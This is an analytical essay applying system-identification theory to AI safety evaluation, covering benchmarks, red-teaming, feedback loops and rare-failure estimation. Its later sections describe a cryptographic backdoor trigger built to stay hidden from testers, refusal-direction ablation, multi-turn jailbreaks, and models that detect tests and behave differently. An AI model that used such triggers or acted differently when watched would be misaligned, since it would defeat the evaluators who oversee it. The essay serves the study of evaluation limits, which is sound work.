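Richer inputs help to estimate a parameter only if some input could reveal it. *On Structural Identifiability* (Bellman and Åström, 1970) introduced the term structural identifiability for the question of how far input-output measurements can determine a system's internal structure. The question assumes ideal data, but even ideal data could not determine the friction in Ashby's mechanical system.

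Even an experimenter who can see a system's whole state may face this limit. *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (2026) defines the set of alternatives that no choice of input can distinguish from a given linear system. Such alternatives arise, for example, when the inputs cannot affect one of the state variables, as with the mode that stayed at zero in every test.

A parameter is practically identifiable if the finite, noisy data an experimenter can collect determine it with useful precision. Suppose each reading of the two-parameter system has noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the input alternates between 1.01 and 0.99. This input is persistently exciting of order 2, so in principle it determines both parameters. A hundred readings give b₁ + b₂ with a standard error of 0.1. But b₁ − b₂ affects the output only through the input's deviations of 0.01 from its mean,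 so its standard error is 10, too large to distinguish a difference of 3 from 0. Reducing that error to 0.1 would take a million readings. An input that alternates between 2 and 0 would give the same precision with a hundred.

An engineer can check whether the data determine a parameter by fixing it at a series of values, re-fitting all the others each time, and plotting how well the model fits. *Efficient data collection for establishing practical identifiability via active learning* explains that if the curve is flat on at least one side of the best estimate, the data do not determine the parameter. More or better data may solve this problem. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* warns modellers who blame their software for a structural problem that more or better data cannot solve it.

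### How much data is enough

Classical identification theory mostly describes what happens as the data grow without limit. Newer finite-sample results give the number of readings after which the error is below a chosen size with a chosen probability. According to *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022), early finite-sample guarantees relied heavily on the system being stable, so that the effect of its past gradually faded. Many later guarantees do not require stability, and systems in which this effect fades faster can even be harder to learn.

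In a one-variable example, the state at each step is a times its previous value plus random noise, and the engineer wants to estimate a. With 1,000 readings, the standard error is about 0.032 if a is 0 and 0.014 if a is 0.9. When a is large, the effects of past disturbances last longer, so the state varies more and the engineer can estimate more precisely how each value depends on the last.

*Optimal Centered Active Excitation in Linear System Identification* (2026) studies how to choose inputs that make learning as fast as possible. It proves a minimum number of samples needed by any method whose inputs average zero, including the common practice of injecting random noise. It also gives an efficient algorithm with a matching guarantee, which assumes that the experimenter can reset the state. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Learning Partially Observed Stochastic Linear Time-Invariant State-Space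 Systems* (2026) covers systems with hidden state. Its analysis uses a single constant that is positive only if the parameters are identifiable and the data are exciting enough.

An evaluator who can reset a language model meets the first of these papers' assumptions more easily than most engineers do. But both papers also assume that the system is linear, and language models are not.

### Inputs outside the tested range

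Linearity lets an engineer test a system on a few inputs and predict its response to all others. Once the engineer knows b₁ and b₂, they can calculate the effect of an input of 1,000 without applying one. If the input has ten possible levels, the last two inputs have 100 possible combinations, and two well-chosen noise-free readings are enough to predict the response to all of them. If the response could be any function of the last two inputs, the engineer would have to test all 100 combinations, and if it depended on the last ten inputs, they would have to test ten billion.

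In *Nonlinear System Identification*, Schoukens and Ljung (2019) compare a linear model to a flat plane, which a few points determine, and a nonlinear model to a curved surface. Data give no information about the curved surface outside the region sampled. They advise engineers to avoid extrapolation "at all cost" unless physical knowledge supplies the shape of the surface, and to validate the model on data that cover its intended use.

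A wrong model can pass validation if the test inputs are poorly chosen. Suppose the true system is y = u³, but an engineer assumes it is a straight line through the origin and tests it with inputs of −1, 0 and 1. The line y = u fits every reading and will pass any number of fresh tests with the same inputs. At u = 10, however, it predicts 10, while the system produces 1,000. If the engineer had tested only with −2 and 2, the best line would have been y = 4u. With more data, the estimated slope converges, but to a value that depends on the inputs.

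Even a slight misspecification can produce a model with properties the system lacks. Ljung describes the system y = u + 0.01u³, which has no memory and is almost linear. For a certain bounded input, a standard method returns a linear model that has memory and responds very strongly to slow changes in the input.

Engineers can accept a misspecified model, since all models simplify. Ljung advises aiming for "reasonable approximations" rather than the truth. Where the model class is too simple, Schoukens and Ljung suggest weighting the fit so that the errors are small in the range that matters, even if they are larger elsewhere. This is sensible if the engineer can keep the system within that range, but a company that offers a chatbot to the public has much less control over the chatbot's inputs.

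### Benchmarks as input signals

A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts. In engineering terms, it is an input signal that somebody chose in advance, and it may be a narrow one. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prompt that asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 for racist slurs. The model refused and offered to help address discriminatory language instead. When the researchers generated variations of the prompt, it did not refuse consistently. They conclude that its refusals depended partly on the wording, but not that it had memorised the original prompt. Other researchers found a similar dependence on wording when they rephrased harmful requests in the past tense.

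Testing with a single wording is like using the constant input, which revealed b₁ + b₂ but nothing about b₁ − b₂. A thousand near-copies of one prompt would measure the refusal rate for that wording very precisely, but not how the wording affects the rate. Persistent excitation is only an analogy here, though. Under the theorem, the number of parameters in a linear model determines how varied the input must be to identify them. Nobody has a corresponding count for a language model, so an evaluator cannot calculate whether a benchmark is varied enough.

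The form of a test can also prevent it from revealing some behaviours. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tests whether rewording or restructuring a prompt gets a model to break its rules. Each test consists of one prompt and one response, with no memory between tests, and the benchmark explicitly excludes attacks that adapt over several turns. Separate pulses would be enough to test a linear system, since its response to a sequence is the sum of its responses to the parts. But a system that multiplies its last two inputs, y(t) = u(t−1)·u(t−2), gives zero after any single pulse and responds only to two in a row. Similarly, a model might refuse a harmful request made in one message but comply when a user spreads it over five. Single-prompt tests can't detect this, however many an evaluator runs.

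The proportion of each kind of prompt matters as well as the variety. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of toxic messages that are rare in a benchmark but common among some of the model's users.

### Red-teaming and adaptive tests

Red-teaming is the evaluators' version of input design. Testers search for inputs that make a model misbehave instead of working through a fixed list. In *System Identification Overview*, Ljung (2013) advises engineers to concentrate the input's power where a good fit is essential and where disturbances are strongest. A red team follows the first half of this advice when it spends most of its time on the failures that would do the most harm.

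Choosing inputs based on earlier results seems to help an investigator. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) had language models act as experimenters and work out hidden programs, formal languages and equations. The models did better when they could query the black box than when they only received recorded examples, because they could test edge cases and correct their beliefs.

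But adaptive testing makes results harder to compare. *CART* (2026) describes red-teaming in which a judge's verdict on each response guides the next probes, so a different judge leads to different prompts. To compare the judges on the same evidence, the researchers also had them score a fixed set of stored prompts and responses. Because earlier verdicts guide the choice of prompts, the share of a red team's prompts that succeed does not estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use.

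Another group of researchers has borrowed methods for choosing test questions from education, where they have a precise mathematical basis. Item response theory assigns each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is

p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ−β))

The Fisher information, which measures how much an answer reveals about θ, is then proportional to p(1 − p). *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) explains that the information is largest when the model has an even chance of success and close to zero when the result is nearly certain. One question that the model has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly gives about as much information as 25 questions with a 99 per cent chance.

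*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) picks each question by its Fisher information at the current estimate of the model's ability. For one common-sense benchmark, the most informative questions changed drastically as a model's training progressed. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) extends the approach to several abilities at once. It uses criteria from optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with choosing experiments that make estimates as precise as possible.

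An evaluator has to interpret the results of such tests through the fitted model. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), which studies tests of an agent that its developers keep changing, warns that the raw pass rate on the selected questions may not match the pass rate on the full benchmark. If the method always finds questions that each model has an even chance of passing, a strong model and a weak one will both pass about half of them.

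Adaptive choice is not always better. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) compared several rules for choosing questions in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* and found that picking uniformly at random sometimes beat more elaborate rules. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) used smaller or similar-sized models to choose the test questions for models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. The results were positive overall across four datasets and four set-ups, but the method performed poorly in one case where a 70-billion-parameter model chose questions for another of the same size.

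*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies these methods to safety benchmarks. The theorem about Fisher information does apply here, but it concerns only the precision of the estimate of θ, and it holds only if the assumed curve is right. A model that refuses every harmful request except those containing a secret phrase does not have a single level of safety that all the questions measure. An evaluator using the method would also tend to avoid prompts that the model almost certainly refuses, because they provide little information about θ. But the evaluator may need to know about the rare failures on those prompts.

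### A structure that would allow extrapolation

A regularity in language models' output offers the best prospect of predicting untested responses. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) arranged models' scores for possible tokens in a table, with a row for each prompt and a column for each continuation. They found that in a wide range of models the table had low approximate rank, meaning each row is close to a weighted sum of a few others. They could generate a response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts.

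Here is a small example with invented scores:

| Prompt | Continuation 1 | Continuation 2 | Continuation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | not tested |

An evaluator who knows that the table has rank two can work out from the first two columns that row C is half of row A plus half of row B, so the missing score must be 1. Low rank connects the cells, much as linearity does for an engineer, while Ashby's table had no such connection.

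*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), by the same researchers, proves that an efficient algorithm can learn any model whose table has approximately low rank, if it can query the model's scores. This identification theorem rests on an assumption that measurements on current models support, but it requires more access than text alone. For safety, it matters how the approximation is measured. If it only has to be good on average, a table with a million ordinary rows and one dangerous row can still count as low-rank, and the prediction for the dangerous row may be wrong.

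Other attempts to apply control theory to language models make stronger assumptions or give weaker guarantees. *Filtering Beats Fine Tuning* (2026) treats each token of a prompt as an experiment that reveals something about the model's hidden state. Its analysis uses a linear approximation of the model and assumes that the prompt is persistently exciting, without showing that any actual prompt meets this condition. *GenCtrl* (2026) uses sampling to avoid assuming linearity. It bounds the number of dialogues needed to estimate which outputs a user can steer a model towards, but the bound applies only to inputs drawn from a distribution that the experimenter chooses.

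### Safeguards as a feedback loop

So far the experimenter has chosen the inputs, but often a mechanism such as a thermostat sets them in response to the outputs. Suppose each extra unit of power from a heater warms a room by 1°C, and the thermostat adds two units for every degree the room falls below its target. A draught that would otherwise cool the room by 3°C leaves it 1°C below the target, with two extra units of power. A draught twice as strong leaves it 2°C below, with four extra units. An analyst who looks only at the records of power and temperature sees that the room is colder when the heater's power is higher, and wrongly concludes that each unit of power cools the room by half a degree.

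The half comes from the thermostat and gives no information about the heater. Åström and Eykhoff warn that data from such a loop can yield the inverse of the feedback instead of the system, and *Adaptive Control* (2024) shows that the estimate from a common method approaches the negative of this inverse as the disturbances grow. Engineers often cannot disconnect the controller. *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* (2024) mentions systems that would be unstable, unsafe or too expensive to run without one.

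The engineer can add a known signal. If the engineer feeds in three more units of power while the first draught is blowing, the thermostat cuts back its own contribution, the total rises from two units to three, and the room warms from 1°C below the target to exactly the target. This correctly shows that one more unit of power produces one more degree. With changing draughts, the engineer repeats this at random times and looks only at the changes that correlate with the added signal. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) uses such a signal to remove the bias from linear estimates.

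Safeguards can put an AI model in a similar loop. Suppose a chatbot service's monitor adds stricter instructions whenever the model gives a borderline reply. After such a reply, the model goes on to produce something harmful in 20 per cent of conversations without the stricter instructions and 10 per cent with them. It does so in 1 per cent of all other conversations. In the service's logs, harm therefore appears in 10 per cent of conversations with the stricter instructions and 1 per cent of those without. An analyst could easily conclude that the instructions increase the risk tenfold, when they halve it. To measure their effect, the developer could withhold them at random from half of the conversations that trigger the monitor, which serves the same purpose as the engineer's added signal. This is preferably done with simulated users.

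This lesson also holds for nonlinear systems, because a random choice is unrelated to whatever made the conversation risky. However, random choice gives only the average effect of one safeguard, and the formulas for recovering a whole system extend less easily to nonlinear systems. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) notes that, for these systems, fitting the response to an outside signal reduces the bias but does not eliminate it.

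Evaluators also need to state whether they tested the model alone or the whole system. The MLCommons benchmark can run on either. Suppose one model gives harmful answers to 10 per cent of a set of prompts, and a filter stops 99 per cent of those answers. Another model gives harmful answers to 0.1 per cent of the prompts and has no filter. Users receive harmful answers at the same rate from both, but if someone copies the first model's weights and runs it without the filter, its rate rises to 10 per cent.

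A language model also forms a feedback loop by itself. During its basic training it predicts the next token of text that people wrote, but in use it continues text that it has written, including its own mistakes. *Controllable AI* (2026) compares this to fitting a model without feedback and then using it inside a feedback loop. Such a model can have small prediction errors without feedback and still be arbitrarily poor inside the loop, as with the controller that ignored a delay of a thousandth of a second. The paper calls the task of applying closed-loop identification theory to text generation "entirely open".

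## Estimating rare failures from a finite number of tests

An evaluator who sees no failures in testing still has to estimate how often the model might fail in use. Suppose the tests are independent and the model fails each one with the same unknown probability p. The chance that it passes all m tests is (1 − p)^m. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/m, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/m is the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate.

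After 3,000 clean tests, meaning tests with no failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is one in 1,000. A model that failed this often would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 tests, and would fail about 10,000 times in ten million uses. To lower the limit to one in ten million, the evaluator would need 30 million clean tests.

Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a trial suffers a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that "zero events" does not mean the drug never causes the effect, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* mentions the opposite error, that the rule can make an unobserved side effect seem more common than it is. In a trial of 60 patients, the rule sets an upper limit of 5 per cent for every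 side effect that nobody had, including those the drug cannot cause.

The limit also depends on how well the evaluator can recognise a failure. If the judge that grades a model's answers misses half the harmful ones, the limit doubles to 6/m. A lack of independence between tests can raise the limit even more. If 3,000 prompts are rewordings of 30 questions, and the model treats all the versions of a question alike, the evaluator has in effect run 30 tests and the limit is about 10 per cent.

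### The reliability of aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem decades ago in aviation, where a common requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered this figure reasonable, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But they were concerned that nobody could show that software met the requirement.

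Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to test a system that has a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so an engineer testing one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a rough estimate of the rate.

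Engineers also tried to predict reliability from earlier bugs. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after programmers removed one bug to 0.0008 after they removed six. A line fitted to the logarithms of these figures implied that the program would meet the aviation standard after 23 bugs were removed. But finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each new fault takes longer to find and removing it helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

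Another proposal was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested for independence with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli add that no feasible experiment could establish independence for very reliable software. Suppose two versions failed together once in ten million hours, and that this was hundreds of times more often than independence predicted. A century of testing would still probably reveal no joint failure.

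An AI developer who multiplies a model's failure rate by its filter's failure rate assumes that the two fail independently. Suppose the model wrongly complies with one harmful request in 1,000, and the filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000. If the errors are independent, one harmful request in a million succeeds, but if the same disguised requests get past both, the figure could be as high as one in 1,000.

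### What a clean record should make us believe

Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which combines what an observer believed before the tests with what the tests showed. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they derived a simple formula. After a time t₀ without failure, the probability of a further time t without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To be as confident about the next 10⁹ hours, the observer would need to have seen 10⁹ hours without failure. After 3,000 tests without failure, the same formula gives a 0.03 per cent chance that the next ten million uses will all succeed.

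A more optimistic starting belief changes the answer, but the answer then depends mostly on that belief. Littlewood and Strigini found that an observer who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, after only 1,000 such hours of testing, must already believe something close to that conclusion before the test. A developer's track record could justify some optimism. If all of its previous n products met the standard, and the observer started with no opinion about its methods, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92 per cent, provided that the new product is like the old ones.

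The starting belief could also include some chance that the system has no faults at all. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that good engineering practice is evidence for such perfection, not for any particular failure rate. Suppose an observer thinks a system is equally likely to be perfect or to have a failure rate between 0 and 1, with every rate equally likely. After 3,000 clean tests, the probability that it is perfect rises from 50 per cent to 99.97 per cent. But if the alternative to perfection is a system that fails once in 100,000 uses, the same tests raise the probability only to 51 per cent, because such a system would almost certainly have passed them too. A failure rate of exactly zero is seldom plausible for a language model, because the model usually gives even unwanted tokens a small probability.

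AI evaluators have one advantage over the engineers of 1993. Flight software receives ten or more inputs a second, so an hour of use involves tens of thousands of chances to fail. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received only one input a month, and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure at the aviation standard would be 16 days. A language model that answers a few questions a day for each user is closer to this case, and an evaluator can run many copies at once. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini agreed that faster computers had made much longer tests feasible, but noted that the doubt then shifts to whether the test software works and whether outputs are judged correctly. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the resources available for testing.

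More computing power does not fix unrepresentative tests. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert it into a figure for another environment.

### Triggers that are rare in tests and common in use

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Vishal Srivastava (2026) calculates how large the error can be when testing and use differ. The calculation concerns a model that behaves safely unless its input contains a trigger, and uses three quantities:

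- ε is the probability that a test input contains the trigger (or an upper limit on it).
- δ is the probability that an input in deployment contains the trigger (or a lower limit on it).
- L is the difference between the model's average loss on inputs with the trigger and on inputs without it. Loss measures harm on a scale from 0 to 1.

One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that its developer tested almost entirely on clear roads. If the trigger is snow, ε is small, but δ is close to 1 for a customer who lives where it snows all the time.

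Suppose a tester draws m inputs at random from the test distribution, sees only the outputs, and has to estimate the model's average loss in deployment. The box may contain a safe model or an unsafe one, and the two behave identically except when the trigger is present. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The chance that none of the m tests contains the trigger is at least (1 − ε)^m. When this happens, the record gives no indication of which model is in the box.
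2. In deployment, the average losses of the two models differ by at least δL.
3. Whatever estimate the tester makes, it is at least δL/2 away from the true figure for one of the two models.
4. If the two models are equally likely, the tester has at least an even chance of making an error this large. The expected error is therefore at least ½ × δL/2 × (1 − ε)^m.

This gives Srivastava's bound for passive testing:

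expected error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

The bound holds for the average error over the two models, so it also holds for whichever model gives the larger error. The bound could be twice as large, because for any estimate the two errors add up to at least δL, which makes their average at least δL/2.

In the worst case, every deployment input contains the trigger and the trigger always causes the greatest possible harm, so δ and L are both 1. If one test input in 10,000 contains the trigger, the bound is:

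| Number of tests (m) | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that no test contains the trigger | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| Expected error is at least | 0.248 | 0.226 | 0.092 | 0.002 |

With 1,000 tests, the tester's estimate of a loss between 0 and 1 is wrong by at least 0.226 on average. By the rule of three, 1,000 tests without a failure imply a failure rate of at most 0.3 per cent, but only for inputs like those in the tests. If the trigger were equally common in testing and in use, δ would equal ε, and the lower bound on the average error after 1,000 tests would be at most about 0.0001, whatever ε was. The large error therefore comes from the difference in the trigger's frequency between testing and use.

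Srivastava also calculates how many random tests it takes to find a trigger. If one test input in 1,000 contains it, the tester needs 1,000 tests on average to find it. The tester has a 95 per cent chance of finding it within 2,996 tests and a 99 per cent chance within 4,606. The 95 per cent figure is the rule of three in reverse. These numbers assume that the model misbehaves every time the trigger appears and that the tester always notices. If the trigger worked only one time in ten, the tester would need about ten times as many tests.

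### Testers who can choose their inputs

The passive bound assumes that the tester keeps to the test distribution, which red teams don't do. Srivastava's adaptive bound covers a tester who can submit any input and choose each one in the light of earlier answers:

expected error ≥ (εL/4)(1 − mε)

To prove it, Srivastava chooses the triggers at random. A secret formula assigns every possible input a number between 0 and 1, and the unsafe model misbehaves on inputs whose number is below ε. The tester can't learn anything about an untried input's number from earlier answers. So however they choose inputs, each new one has probability ε of being a trigger, and the probability that m inputs include a trigger is at most mε. If they include none, the test record is the same as a safe model's.

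With the same figures as before (ε = 0.0001, L = 1 and 1,000 tests), the adaptive bound is 0.0000225, about 10,000 times smaller than the passive one. It is smaller because δ has dropped out of the formula, not because the tester can choose inputs, which gives no advantage against a random trigger. A trigger scattered at random over all possible inputs is, on average, equally rare among the inputs that users send and those that testers try. The unsafe model therefore misbehaves in about one use in 10,000. This is much less harmful than a model that passes its tests and then fails every customer, but it could still mean 1,000 harmful answers in ten million uses.

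A large risk can stay hidden only if its trigger is common in deployment and testers can't reproduce it. Snow doesn't meet this condition, because a tester who thinks of snow can drive in it. A date or a company's standard instructions wouldn't meet it either if the evaluator could copy them into the test.

Srivastava uses a trapdoor one-way function to construct a trigger that does meet the condition. Such a function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret called the trapdoor. Every input has two parts, and it counts as a trigger if applying the function to the second part gives the first. If each part is 128 bits long and the tester picks both at random, the probability of a match is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The deployment software, however, has the trapdoor, so it can compute a matching second part for any first part and turn every input into a trigger. Then ε is practically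 zero and δ is 1. Srivastava concludes that no tester with realistic computing power can judge whether the model is safe noticeably better than by guessing.

This conclusion holds only if the tester cannot compute the function even in the easy direction. A tester who could would pick any second part, calculate the first part from it, and submit the pair. Srivastava acknowledges that the result fails if the tester has any way to compute the function, for example because the model checks for the trigger by calling a public service. The function therefore has to be hidden inside the model. A trigger based on a digital signature would need less secrecy, because only the holder of a key can produce a signature, even though anyone can check one.

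The cryptographic case requires someone to build the function into the model and the trapdoor into the software around it, so it is a better description of sabotage than of an accident of training. Srivastava says that these are worst cases and that the theorems don't imply that typical trained models have such triggers. A model could also separate ε from δ without any cryptography if it recognised when it was being tested.

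### Rare answers to ordinary prompts

Even when test inputs resemble those in deployment, a finite set of tests may contain too few rare failures to estimate their frequency precisely. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often a model misbehaves in realistic conversations, becomes less precise as the behaviour becomes rarer. Several groups have therefore tried to estimate rare failures without waiting for them to occur by chance.

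Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied failures caused by random token choice. They gave five models 313 undisguised harmful requests. For each request, they first took one answer by always choosing the most probable next token, then drew 10,000 answers at random. A judge model scored every answer, and the table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

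| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Two of the models also changed places in the safety ranking after about 1,000 answers per request. Some of the increase may be due to the judge, which Angell and colleagues acknowledge can make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one answer in 10,000, it will flag at least one answer for 63 per cent of requests even if every answer is harmless. The lower figures for Phi-4 and Olmo suggest that the judge erred less often than this on their answers, but it may have erred more often on other models' answers.

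Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of each model, drew answers from that, and corrected for the difference. Suppose the real model gives a certain harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and the unsafe version gives it with probability 0.2. Each time the answer appears, the evaluator counts it as 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, of a failure. In 500 answers from the unsafe version it appears about 100 times, which adds up to 0.05 of a failure, or 0.0001 per answer, the same as the real model's probability. An evaluator who drew 500 answers from the real model would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing no failure.

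The researchers made the unsafe version by finding a direction in the model's activations associated with refusing and partly removing it. They kept this version close to the original by blending the two models' token probabilities and by switching to the original after the first few tokens. The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for made-up facts, on a small set of leading questions.

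The method requires the evaluator to alter the model's activations, so it is not a black-box method. The comparison covers only failures common enough to appear in 10,000 ordinary answers. Angell and colleagues report some much smaller probabilities, down to 5 × 10⁻¹², which are too small to check this way.

Importance sampling can give very inaccurate estimates if the unsafe version rarely fails in one of the ways that the real model does. Suppose the real model has two harmful answers, each with probability 0.0001, and the unsafe version gives one with probability 0.2 but the other with probability only 0.000001. In 500 samples, the evaluator will almost certainly miss the second answer and report about half the true risk. About one set of 500 samples in 2,000 will include it, and it will then count as 100 failures and raise the estimate to about 20 per cent. These rare overestimates make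 the average over many sets correct, even though nearly every estimate is too low.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage and designed a method to reduce it. They train the model to make the rare event more likely, while limiting how far it departs from the original. They tighten this limit when a few samples start to dominate the estimate. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they had established independently, some as low as 10⁻⁹. For the rarest events in their most easily checked group, in which a particular token appears in the output, the method was on average more than 800 times more efficient than ordinary sampling, with training included.

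These estimates are still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2 and events rarer than one in ten million, 95 per cent of estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability on average. If the estimate is 10⁻⁸, the true probability could be anywhere from about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. That may be precise enough to decide whether a risk is tolerable. But the two models tested have only about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the appearance of a token is much easier to define than an agent's decision to delete a database.

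### From tested prompts to untested ones

Both of these methods estimate the risk for one prompt at a time, and a small change of wording can greatly change that risk. Angell and colleagues used another model, Grok-3, to reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get round the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million, but for the riskiest rewording it was 28 per cent. Measuring the first probability exactly would have given an evaluator almost no information about the second.

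Evaluators can extrapolate from a sample of prompts to a larger number. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, does this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Suppose, for example, that one prompt in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁵ chance, and one in 10,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. If the pattern continues, the evaluator can infer that one prompt in a million has at least a 1 per cent chance, without trying a million prompts.

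Measuring these chances by ordinary sampling would have taken too many samples, so the Anthropic researchers used the probability of one fixed harmful text as a substitute. Angell and colleagues replaced this substitute with their own estimates. If F is the share of prompts whose risk is at most some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds the threshold is 1 − Fⁿ. If one prompt in 1,000 exceeds it, there is a 63 per cent chance that 1,000 new prompts will include at least one that does. Angell's team estimated F from 30 per cent of their 7,725 reworded requests, and the formula predicted the worst cases in the other 70 per cent well.

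They split the requests at random, though, so the prompts they measured and the prompts they made predictions about came from the same distribution, and most of the original questions must have had rewordings in both groups. In Srivastava's terms, δ was equal to ε. The experiment is good evidence that extrapolation works when the two distributions match, but they may not match in deployment. Butler and Finelli's warning also applies here, because a curve that fits the failures common enough to observe may not hold for much rarer ones, and a prompt with a secret trigger would not lie on the curve.

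*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that finding a failure by red-teaming is not the same as estimating its probability. Eshra and colleagues try to do both with RARETRAP, a method that searches for severe failures while tracking how rare they are. It needs only a model's answers, so it works through a public interface.

RARETRAP defines a distribution of prompts by drawing a short list of random numbers and converting them into a string of tokens using a separate, openly available model. To estimate how often a random prompt makes a model write an extremely long answer, the evaluator tries a batch of prompts, keeps the 10 per cent that produced the longest answers, and makes small random changes to them to get a new batch whose answers are at least as long. After three such stages, the prompts are among the one in 1,000 that produce the longest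 answers. If 30 per cent of the last batch pass the target length, the estimated probability is 0.001 × 0.3, or 0.0003.

Eshra and colleagues applied the method to ten open-weight models, measuring excessive length and pointless repetition, and to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, measuring length only. They could estimate the probability of severe behaviour with as few as 200 evaluations. The estimates varied considerably with both the model and the distribution of prompts. The prompts were strings of tokens generated from random numbers rather than questions people had asked, so the researchers say that the probabilities are useful for comparing models but do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

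The method also needs failures that come in degrees. An answer can be a little too long or far too long, for example, so the search can move towards the worst cases step by step. A model with a ten-token trigger, like Moore's combination lock, gives no sign that a prompt is getting closer, so every prompt in the first batch would get the same score and the evaluator would have no reason to keep one over another.

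## Systems that can tell when they are being tested

Srivastava needed cryptography to construct a trigger that is rare in tests and common in use. A box that responds to signs of a test can produce the same gap between test results and behaviour in use without cryptography. Classical identification excludes this possibility because it assumes that a box's behaviour does not depend on whether anyone is studying it. For example, an engineer who works out an amplifier's equations in a laboratory expects them to hold when the amplifier is in a radio.

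Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* treats the box and the experimenter as one system with feedback, since each acts on the other. On this view, a protocol describes the pair, and a customer who takes the tester's place forms a different pair with the same box. But the box can respond to the change only through its inputs, so if it behaves differently for the customer, the customer must have given it different inputs or brought it into a different state. The evaluator still faces Ashby's problem of empty cells, but they now stay empty because testers' inputs differ from everyone else's.

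The feedback also continues after the test, because developers act on the results. Suppose a developer retrains a model until it passes and releases only models that pass. A change that improves the model's behaviour only in tests then helps it pass as much as one that improves its behaviour everywhere. This process could produce test-dependent behaviour without anyone intending it.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

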